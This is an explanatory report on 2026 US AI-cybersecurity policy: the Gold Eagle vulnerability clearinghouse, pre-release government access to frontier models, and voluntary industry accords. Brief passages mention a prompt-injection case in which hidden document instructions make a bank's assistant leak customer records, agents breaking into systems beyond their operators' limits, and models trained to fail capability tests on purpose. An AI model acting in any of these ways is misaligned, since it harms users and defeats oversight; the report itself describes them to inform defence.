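2. to discover flaws and check that they are real;
3. to coordinate and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches.

Section 2(e) gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget the same 30 days to determine whether any existing federal grant programme had funds that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". He did not have to award a grant or publish his answer. The choice of recipients is also odd, because the grants would help people build better tools for finding flaws when the shortage is of people to fix them. Moussouris wants governments to fund open-source maintainers instead, which would do more to reduce the backlog.

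### The July launch and the August software

The name "Gold Eagle" refers to both an organisation and a piece of software, which the government introduced a month apart.

On 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws from across industries. Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A senior official said at the launch briefing that Gold Eagle was taking in and validating reports. But its administrators were still building a way to share the details without leaking them.

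CISA and Treasury released the software on 14 August. It takes in vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and checks whether the flaws are real. CISA describes the tool only as sorting reports that other people send in, whereas some coverage of the July launch had described Gold Eagle as using AI to find and fix flaws.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

A successful report goes to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform. VINCE is CISA's main tool for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and everyone publishes once a fix is ready. CISA did not build the platform, which the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)* describes as the centre's own. The centre is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research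 organisation at Carnegie Mellon University.

Take the invented flaw in the PDF converter again, and suppose that a volunteer maintains the program. Three companies find the flaw with AI models in the same week. From the descriptions that CISA and the White House have given, the reports should then go through these steps:

1. Each company submits its report to Gold Eagle. CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE directly.
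2. The software recognises that the three reports describe the same flaw and combines them.
3. Gold Eagle validates the flaw, which means checking that it is real and that an attacker could use it.
4. Engineers from industry and government rank it against other flaws. This one should rank fairly high, because many public websites run the converter and the flaw gives an attacker total control.
5. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, where the maintainer, the finders and the coordinators can work on a fix in private.
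6. The maintainer releases the fix, and everyone publishes at the same time. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* gives simultaneous disclosure as its goal, so that users learn about the flaw and the remedy together.

By then the flaw has a CVE number, and the Bureau of Permits has 14 days to repair its public website.

Gold Eagle could help open-source maintainers most by giving a volunteer one checked report instead of three unchecked ones. The volunteer still has to write the fix unless one of the engineers helps.

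The official accounts differ on which system sorts the reports. According to CISA's explanation, reported by ExecutiveGov, Gold Eagle does the initial sorting and passes suitable reports to VINCE. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in the reports and use AI to rank them for the CERT Coordination Center. The difference affects which organization needs the money and staff when reports pile up.

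### What Gold Eagle cannot do

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), summarizing reporting by Nextgov. So it cannot order a repair if the maintainer never replies, or if the converter belongs to a company that would rather work on new features. It also cannot make anyone report a flaw or join the initiative.

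CISA can pressure an unresponsive software maker in one way, by publishing the flaw. Its disclosure policy allows this 45 days after CISA first tries to contact the maker, even if no fix exists. Publication warns users and embarrasses the maker, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw, so CISA has good reason to use the threat sparingly.

Gold Eagle cannot install patches on other people's machines. It can tell a water utility that a fix exists, but the utility needs staff to test it and may have to shut down equipment to install it. CISA's repair deadlines for federal agencies do not apply to the utility.

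At the launch, the administration did not name the participating companies, specify which agency would run daily operations, or explain how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Some participants have since become known or had already announced their plans. Anthropic said it would take part. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* confirms that WaterISAC, which shares security information within the water sector, is involved, and tells members how to apply to join directly. Bodies like WaterISAC could matter more than the well-known companies because they already have contact details for small utilities that may not see a White House announcement.

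### Whether the government needs its own clearinghouse

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had no need to step in, because the private sector was doing a great job. He has a point about the competition. Shortly before Gold Eagle appeared, three private efforts had started:

- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation with support from Anthropic and Microsoft among others, coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software.
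- Athena, from the security company Chainguard with partners such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, coordinates findings about the same kind of software.
- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes.

A fourth body does not obviously reduce duplication. Moussouris adds that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scans only among its own participants, because other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like and contacting maintainers directly. She thinks a more realistic gain would be stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

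The government knows things the private clearinghouses don't, such as which industries foreign intelligence services are trying to infiltrate. It could use that knowledge to tell maintainers which flaws to fix first and hospitals which patches to install immediately. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, considers telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government", even though his company runs a rival effort. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, similarly argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared findings would most help local governments and other small operators that cannot find the flaws themselves.

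Lorenc is less impressed by the plan to validate reports. He calls the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. That is probably true of well-funded companies, but a service open to anyone will also get reports from people with weaker models and less patience, and will still need to check them.

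CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. That answers the charge that the government is taking over. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, asked why the government did not give the money and staff to the existing vulnerability-sharing bodies, and CISA's description does not answer that question.

### Treasury's role and the shortage of analysts

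Putting Treasury in charge drew some of the sharpest criticism, though the choice has some logic because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris argues that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, and that Treasury has neither. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that expressly lets the agency receive information about vulnerabilities affecting critical infrastructure. Stamos proposes restaffing CISA and letting it do the job Congress gave it.

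CISA responds that it helps run the clearinghouse, and the August software suggests that it does much of the practical work. If so, Treasury's leadership matters less to a researcher reporting a flaw than the critics fear. It may matter more when the two agencies disagree about money or which sector comes first. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that Trump dismissed the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle to reporters, and appointed Kirsten Davies, formerly Unilever's cybersecurity chief.

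Staffing is a harder problem. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months. CISA hopes automation will help. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, the agency's acting head of vulnerability management, said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the submissions first. That caseload is several times the number of flaws FIRST expects the whole CVE list to gain in 2026. AI can discard duplicates at that scale, but it would be less help in persuading a reluctant company to fix its product.

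### Which flaws can wait

No organisation can repair every software flaw, so Gazlay also urged agencies to concentrate on machines that face the internet and flaws known to have been exploited. He said that "most vulnerabilities don't need to get patched". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, similarly called for "ruthless prioritization" in August.

It is hard to know which flaws are safe to ignore. In the same speech, Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only knock a system offline, into one that let an attacker run code on it remotely. A ranking made before that discovery would have put the flaw too low. Gold Eagle would need to review old rankings as models improve, which would add to the work the ranking was meant to reduce.

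Moussouris also doubts that one central ranking can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She is right about the final decision, since only the hospital knows which machine is keeping a patient alive. A central ranking could still help a maintainer decide which of 40 reports to open first.

### A list of unrepaired flaws as a target

A database of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to an intruder. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies when they could find the flaws in one place. The government's record on protecting secrets gives reason to doubt that it could secure such a database. She points out that access keys belonging to CISA sat in a public code repository for six months. Cybernews reported that in November, Treasury had to take some of its financial crimes bureau's systems offline after an intrusion.

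Nothing in that account connects the November intrusion to Gold Eagle, and VINCE belongs to an institute at Carnegie Mellon, not to Treasury. A well-guarded central store could be safer than the inboxes of a thousand volunteers, but a break-in there could expose the unrepaired flaws of hundreds of projects instead of one. Fixing reported flaws sooner reduces that danger, which is another reason to hire analysts.

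Moussouris also urged the government to record repair rates and times before Gold Eagle began, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. MeriTalk's account of Gazlay's October speech reports how many cases the system was preparing for, but not how many flaws had been repaired. The claim of "unprecedented" coordination remains unproven until CISA or Treasury publishes that number and a baseline to compare it with.

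### The 2015 law that makes companies willing to share

A company that tells the government about a flaw risks having its report used in a lawsuit or passed to a regulator. Competitors that share security information may also worry about antitrust law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of vulnerabilities, and "defensive measures", such as a way to block an attack. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the act protects companies from liability for sharing such information and for monitoring networks. The act also provides antitrust protection, confidentiality and some protection from regulators. Companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

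The act's protections cover sharing information about a flaw, but not the harm the flaw causes. If criminals use a flaw in a company's software to rob its customers, the company can't defend itself merely by showing that it reported the flaw to Gold Eagle. The act also doesn't require anyone to share information or act on a warning they receive.

How well the act fits Gold Eagle is less certain. With some exceptions, a company that sends information to the government electronically is protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process. CISA is part of that department, but Treasury is not, and a university institute runs VINCE. Wiley Rein advises companies that are unsure of their protection to consult lawyers, and suggests that Gold Eagle's participation contracts could fill gaps. A contract could promise confidentiality, but it could not stop someone who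 hadn't signed it from suing.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may hesitate to report flaws, especially those without a fix, because they don't know what protection they would get. He cited the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what the company had told investors about its security, then dropped the case two years later. The suit concerned public statements rather than information shared under the 2015 act, but it could still make security chiefs reluctant to report flaws voluntarily.

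### Whether Congress will extend it

The act was due to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed that October during a government shutdown, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. At the July launch, a senior official told The Record that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), would extend the act to 2035. According to MeriTalk, the section would also:

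- define AI and critical infrastructure in the act;
- update the government's procedures for sharing;
- address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity;
- require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time and to offer voluntary technical help to those who use them.

Thirty-five business associations, including groups for banks, hospitals and water utilities, asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep section 1706 in the final bill.

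By early November the House had passed its bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own. A vote to start debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, the day Gold Eagle launched. Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the defence budget, not to the sharing law. The law's fate was tied to that dispute, and Congress would have about a month left after returning from its election recess.

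Gold Eagle could keep operating without the act, but companies would have less legal protection when they share information with it. Another short extension would preserve that protection only temporarily, so a company deciding whether to build a permanent connection to Gold Eagle would still have to plan for the law to lapse again. If the act expired, its protections would still cover information that companies had already shared, but not new reports.

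### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

A year before Gold Eagle, the July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a different body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to share information about AI-related security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

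The name follows a model from the late 1990s, in which companies in the same sector share warnings about attacks. WaterISAC is one example. The AI centre would differ because AI is used in every sector, and because it would also cover attacks on AI systems themselves. A bank might warn others that an attacker had hidden instructions in a document to make the bank's AI assistant reveal customer records. Gold Eagle could handle a flaw in the program that runs the assistant, but its process is poorly suited to a trick that works on many models and has no patch.

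Neither Order 14409 nor the launch statement for Gold Eagle mentions the AI centre. The two bodies could work well together, with the centre passing on Gold Eagle's warnings as WaterISAC plans to do for water utilities. If they had to compete for the same few experts at CISA, Gold Eagle would have the stronger claim under the order.

### Compulsory reporting in the EU and China

Gold Eagle relies on companies to volunteer what they know about software flaws. The EU and China require software makers to report flaws, though they differ on what must be reported.

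| | US: Gold Eagle | EU: Cyber Resilience Act | China: 2021 vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Makers of network products in China |
| Which flaws | Whatever participants choose to send | Flaws that attackers are actively using | Any flaw the maker learns of in its products |
| First deadline | None | 24 hours | 48 hours |
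| Who receives the report | The clearinghouse, through CISA's reporting channels | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The EU's reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the act. After the 24-hour warning, the maker must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act has lighter rules for the non-profit bodies that support open-source projects and does not fine them. It does not cover hobbyists who publish code outside any business.

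An American company that sells software in Europe can therefore keep an exploited flaw from Gold Eagle but must tell European authorities about it within a day. The EU duty helps governments respond to attacks under way, and it would not have covered most of the flaws that Mythos found, because nobody was known to be exploiting them. Gold Eagle is supposed to get flaws repaired before attacks begin.

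China's rules, which have applied since September 2021, go furthest. They cover flaws that nobody has exploited, restrict publication before a fix is ready, and forbid people from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who found the flaw in the PDF converter could tell its foreign maintainer but could not lawfully report it to Gold Eagle.

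In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered the bug in open-source software that left hundreds of millions of devices exposed, and followed coordinated disclosure practice by reporting it to the software's maintainers. The Chinese ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too.

### When the state that collects flaws also uses them

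China's rules worry foreign security specialists because a government that learns of a flaw before the public does can use it to spy. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in 2023 that information from the ministry's database reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules had probably led Chinese state hackers to use more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that, but neither finding proves that any company's report led to a particular attack.

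The EU faced a milder version of the same objection. In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned lawmakers in an open letter that the planned 24-hour rule would give many government bodies access to a list of unrepaired flaws, and that some of them could misuse it for surveillance. The EU kept the deadline, but in exceptional cases the final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries. The first warning needs little technical detail, which makes it much less useful to spies than a full description of the flaw.

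The same suspicion applies to the United States. The NSA, which section 2(d) names as an adviser on the clearinghouse, collects foreign intelligence by breaking into computers. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a policy published in 2017, US agencies weigh whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Section 2(d) does not prohibit an agency from exploiting a flaw it learns about through Gold Eagle while the maintainer works on a fix.

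The 2015 act gives companies a better safeguard, because the federal government may use information they share under it only to defend systems and for a short list of other purposes, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes. The list does not include collecting foreign intelligence. If Congress lets the act expire, new reports will not have that protection either.

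## Voluntary government access to models before release

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that someone has already found. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers models that could find many more. It invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model before release, so that officials and selected companies can repair their systems before attackers can use it.

### What section 3 sets up

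The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme. They had to consult several other offices, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department whose AI centre was already testing models. The text in the Federal Register describes these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
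2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

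Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The 30 days are counted back from the day the trusted partners get the model, not from the public launch, although many summaries of the order don't clearly distinguish the two dates. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and the public's. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days for a model, or get it the day after the partners do.

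Coverage depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. Designation also creates no duty for the developer. If a developer never approaches the government, the NSA can test its model once the public can use it, but section 3 gives the agency no power to demand earlier access.

Many AI rules instead base their threshold on the computing power used in training, because regulators can measure it in advance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that companies can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and that further training that uses little computing power can make a model more capable without crossing it. A direct test of hacking ability avoids those problems, but the result applies only to the version tested. If the developer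 later improves the model, someone has to notice and retest it, and section 3 doesn't assign that job to anyone.

### An invented model on the calendar

An imaginary company, Northlake, is training a model called Heron. It wants to give Heron to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public six weeks later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early January | Northlake asks the government whether Heron, still in training, is a covered model. The NSA runs the benchmark. |
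| Mid-January | The NSA's director designates Heron. Northlake and the government agree on the terms of access. |
| 30 January | The access period can begin, 30 days before the partners' release. |
| February | Officials test Heron. Northlake and the government choose the partners, say a large bank, an operating-system maker and a water utility. |
| 1 March | The partners get Heron and start searching their own systems for flaws. |
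| 12 April | Northlake releases Heron to the public. |

Only the 30-day limit comes from the order. It sets no deadline for the NSA to tell Northlake whether Heron is covered. If the answer came on 20 February, Northlake would have to postpone its release to the partners or give the government only nine days of access.

If officials discover on 25 February that Heron can take over a bank's network unaided, they can warn banks and ask Northlake to wait, but section 3 doesn't let them stop the release.

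Thirty days would be enough for a federal agency to meet the three-day and 14-day repair deadlines in Directive 26-04 if fixes existed, but most flaws that Heron had only just discovered wouldn't have fixes yet. Software makers have been slow to fix the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so a month is probably too short to repair most of what a model like Heron would find. The six weeks in which the partners have Heron and the public does not could matter more for security, and under the order, Northlake decides how long that period lasts.

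### What a developer gets in return

A company that hands over an unreleased model is trusting the government with one of its most valuable secrets. The order therefore makes access subject to six kinds of "appropriate" requirements. It doesn't define any of them, but for Heron they would plausibly mean the following.

| Requirement | Plausible meaning for Heron |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials keep the test results and technical details secret |
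| Cybersecurity | The government computers that hold or connect to Heron meet an agreed standard of security |
| Insider risk | Only vetted staff can reach Heron, and someone monitors what they do with it |
| Intellectual-property protection | The government gains no right to copy Northlake's methods or pass them to a rival |
| Use | Officials use Heron only for agreed purposes, such as testing |
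| Nondisclosure | People who work with Heron promise in writing not to reveal what they learn |

Section 5(c) bars Northlake from suing under the order to enforce these promises, so it would need a signed agreement with the government. An older statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. This deters leaks by officials but does not keep hackers out.

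The order does not specify what "access" means. Officials could connect to Heron on Northlake's own servers, in which case the weights would never leave the company. But if the NSA runs a copy on a classified network, the weights could also be stolen from there, though that network would probably be well guarded. Limits on use matter just as much, because nothing in section 3 itself would stop the NSA from using Heron to break into foreign computers during the 30 days. Northlake would have to negotiate that limit into its terms.

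### How 90 days became 30

An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the review was voluntary but lasted 90 days, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* lists among Trump's reasons for not signing. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the final length of 30 days as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation.

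There is also a practical argument for the shorter period. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that 90 days is longer than a product cycle in AI. A company that waited that long might launch a model its competitors had already overtaken, so few companies would volunteer. However, the shorter period gives defenders up to 60 fewer days of warning.

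### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by 1 August, as the order required. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The same day, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the White House would discuss it with companies on 4 August.

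Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details hours before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. That is odd, because section 3 told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Officials may have consulted the companies earlier without showing them the result. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

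The administration then decided to keep the framework private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so the decision was the administration's own. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It appears not to have been published since.

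Anyone outside the process therefore has no official answer to some basic questions:

- How capable must a model be to count as covered?
- How long can the NSA take to decide, and can a developer challenge its decision?
- Does the government get the weights, or only a connection to the model?
- What qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner, and can a rejected one appeal?
- Can a developer withdraw halfway through?
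- Does the framework treat models with public weights differently?

Axios reported that officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meetings, and that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part. These models fit the scheme badly because, although a developer can give trusted partners private access first, publishing the weights then gives everyone the model at once.

The status of allied governments is also unclear. Axios could not establish whether any of them could be a trusted partner, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A strict reading of section 3 would give the United States access first, since its 30 days come before the release to "other" partners. British testers, who have often examined models before release, might then have to wait.

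The secrecy also means that outsiders learn a model went through the framework only if the developer or an official discloses it. A developer that attended a briefing may not have submitted a model. The best-documented case of a developer giving the government early access is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but that happened more than a month before the framework was ready.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

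The accounts differ on how far the government controlled the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes a much larger government role, saying that the federal government vetted the partners and that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration.

The request came two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI must have noticed the restrictions on its competitor, and that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank often criticizes Trump, and Adam Conner, who wrote the article, also wrote the October piece on the framework's open questions. But the LessWrong post, written when the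 order came out, had already predicted that taking part would be mandatory in practice.

The administration is legally correct to call the scheme voluntary. Section 3 contains no penalty, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit without a statute authorizing it. The Center for American Progress overstates the conflict when it calls the export restriction a stark contradiction of the order. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licence, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

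Those other powers are also why a company might hesitate to refuse. The government can restrict a developer's exports or stop buying from it, and it had recently done both to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to the request, so its case doesn't reveal how the government would have responded to a refusal. But the government did ask for more than section 3 describes. The order provides for early access and joint selection of partners, whereas OpenAI had to postpone a planned public launch and then waited for clearance. "Licensing" still overstates it, since no rule required OpenAI to apply and the delay lasted 12 days. For a large developer with government customers, though, refusing looks risky enough that participation is only partly voluntary.

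### Predictability and time for repairs

Supporters like the order partly because it does not require developers to get a licence. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, welcomes a "voluntary and phased approach" that puts critical infrastructure and fixing flaws first. The phases matter because the same model can help both defenders and attackers. A bank that gets Heron on 1 March can use it to look for its own weaknesses for six weeks before criminals can use it too.

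A fixed procedure could also make launches easier to plan. Northlake would know months ahead that the government might want up to 30 days, whereas OpenAI had to change its launch plans at the government's request. But only companies that know the rules would benefit. Semafor noted that a company left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs are unhappy about this and that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

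In May, before the order existed, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a lighter proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Developers would share significantly more capable models with the Commerce Department's AI centre a few weeks before release, which would have required no new legal powers. The institute warned that any regulatory "choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations.

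### Secret criteria, favoured partners and developers who stay out

Critics from different political camps object to the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, how officials judge models, who the trusted partners are or why officials made any decision. The Next Web argues that a secret threshold and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

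The test questions are worth keeping secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail on purpose and avoid designation, and a foreign government could learn which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. Neither concern justifies hiding the time limits, the confidentiality terms or the criteria for choosing partners, which the administration could publish while keeping the benchmark classified.

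Favouritism could do the most harm in the choice of partners. Early access is worth money to a bank or security company whose rivals have to wait, and Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing. Juan Londoño, an analyst at Cato, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that the government's role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present rules.

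Without the government, the developer alone would choose which organisations get early access, and the choice would still not be neutral. Anthropic chose alone with Mythos, and on the day Trump signed the order it announced that access would grow from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Officials may know better than Anthropic which small utilities an enemy would attack first. Publishing the selection criteria, and naming the partners after the public launch, would keep the benefit of that knowledge and make favouritism easier to spot.

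The scheme also misses any developer that chooses to stay out. Infosecurity Magazine reports Anthropic's warning that rivals could have comparable models within a year, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A developer with little interest in safeguards also has little reason to volunteer. For now, as supporters can point out, only a few American companies build the most capable models, and they already cooperate. Their cooperation offers no protection against a newcomer or a foreign developer.

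Even if every lab participated, the government would need enough experts to do the testing. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee these models on its own. He suggested a public-private body funded by the labs and backed by regulatory authority.

### Testing agreements in Washington and London

Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to the Commerce Department's centre for pre-release testing since 2024, the James Madison Institute notes. Agreements in May added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so five of the leading American developers had accepted government testing before Trump signed the order. Yet section 3 gives the centre's parent, NIST, only an advisory role and leaves the decisions on covered models to the NSA. The NSA knows much more about hacking, but it is far more secretive,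 and a civilian centre can test for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

The centre has since lost much of its public role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring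 it more money.

It could use the money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

The British institute also depends on developers' consent. The UK government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provide for cooperation with the institute but are not legally binding. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published the results. The institute has kept publishing, and its tests of Mythos gave banks, hospitals and other governments independent evidence of what the model could do. Hospitals are unlikely to see an NSA assessment, though it might be more thorough.

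The American centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still publishes some guidance. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises them. Companies should:

- give each agent as little access as possible and run it on machines that they discard afterwards;
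- let it reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that they monitor;
- restrict the ways in which it could copy model weights;
- be able to stop it quickly;
- expect it to find and exploit any mistake in their defences.

This is the most specific security advice in any of the voluntary arrangements, and it addresses the kind of agent that probed US government sites over the summer. The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so a company that tracks only control incidents would miss some attacks on its own agents.

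### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed months in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis from a law firm, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

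1. internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep them from hacking;
2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent external auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work.

The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so its controls could detect a dangerous agent long before the government's 30 days begin. The controls protect people from the model, but none of the four layers, as Crowell & Moring describe them, requires a company to secure its weights against theft or give the government access to a model. The external auditor reports to the company that hired it.

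Trump called the arrangement self-policing, and in early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that a meeting on 3 December produced some dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

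Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but not the quality of the audit unless someone publishes the findings. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI developers to slow their work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

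Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a few days after ordering agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that nothing released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. After the group's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said it had set out a path for ensuring that the companies kept their promises, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That makes the companies answerable to the group, but Clayton described no penalty for a company that falls behind on its promises.

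So far the Force has mostly commissioned studies. It asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The Force's own report to Trump is due within 120 days, which puts the deadline in February 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

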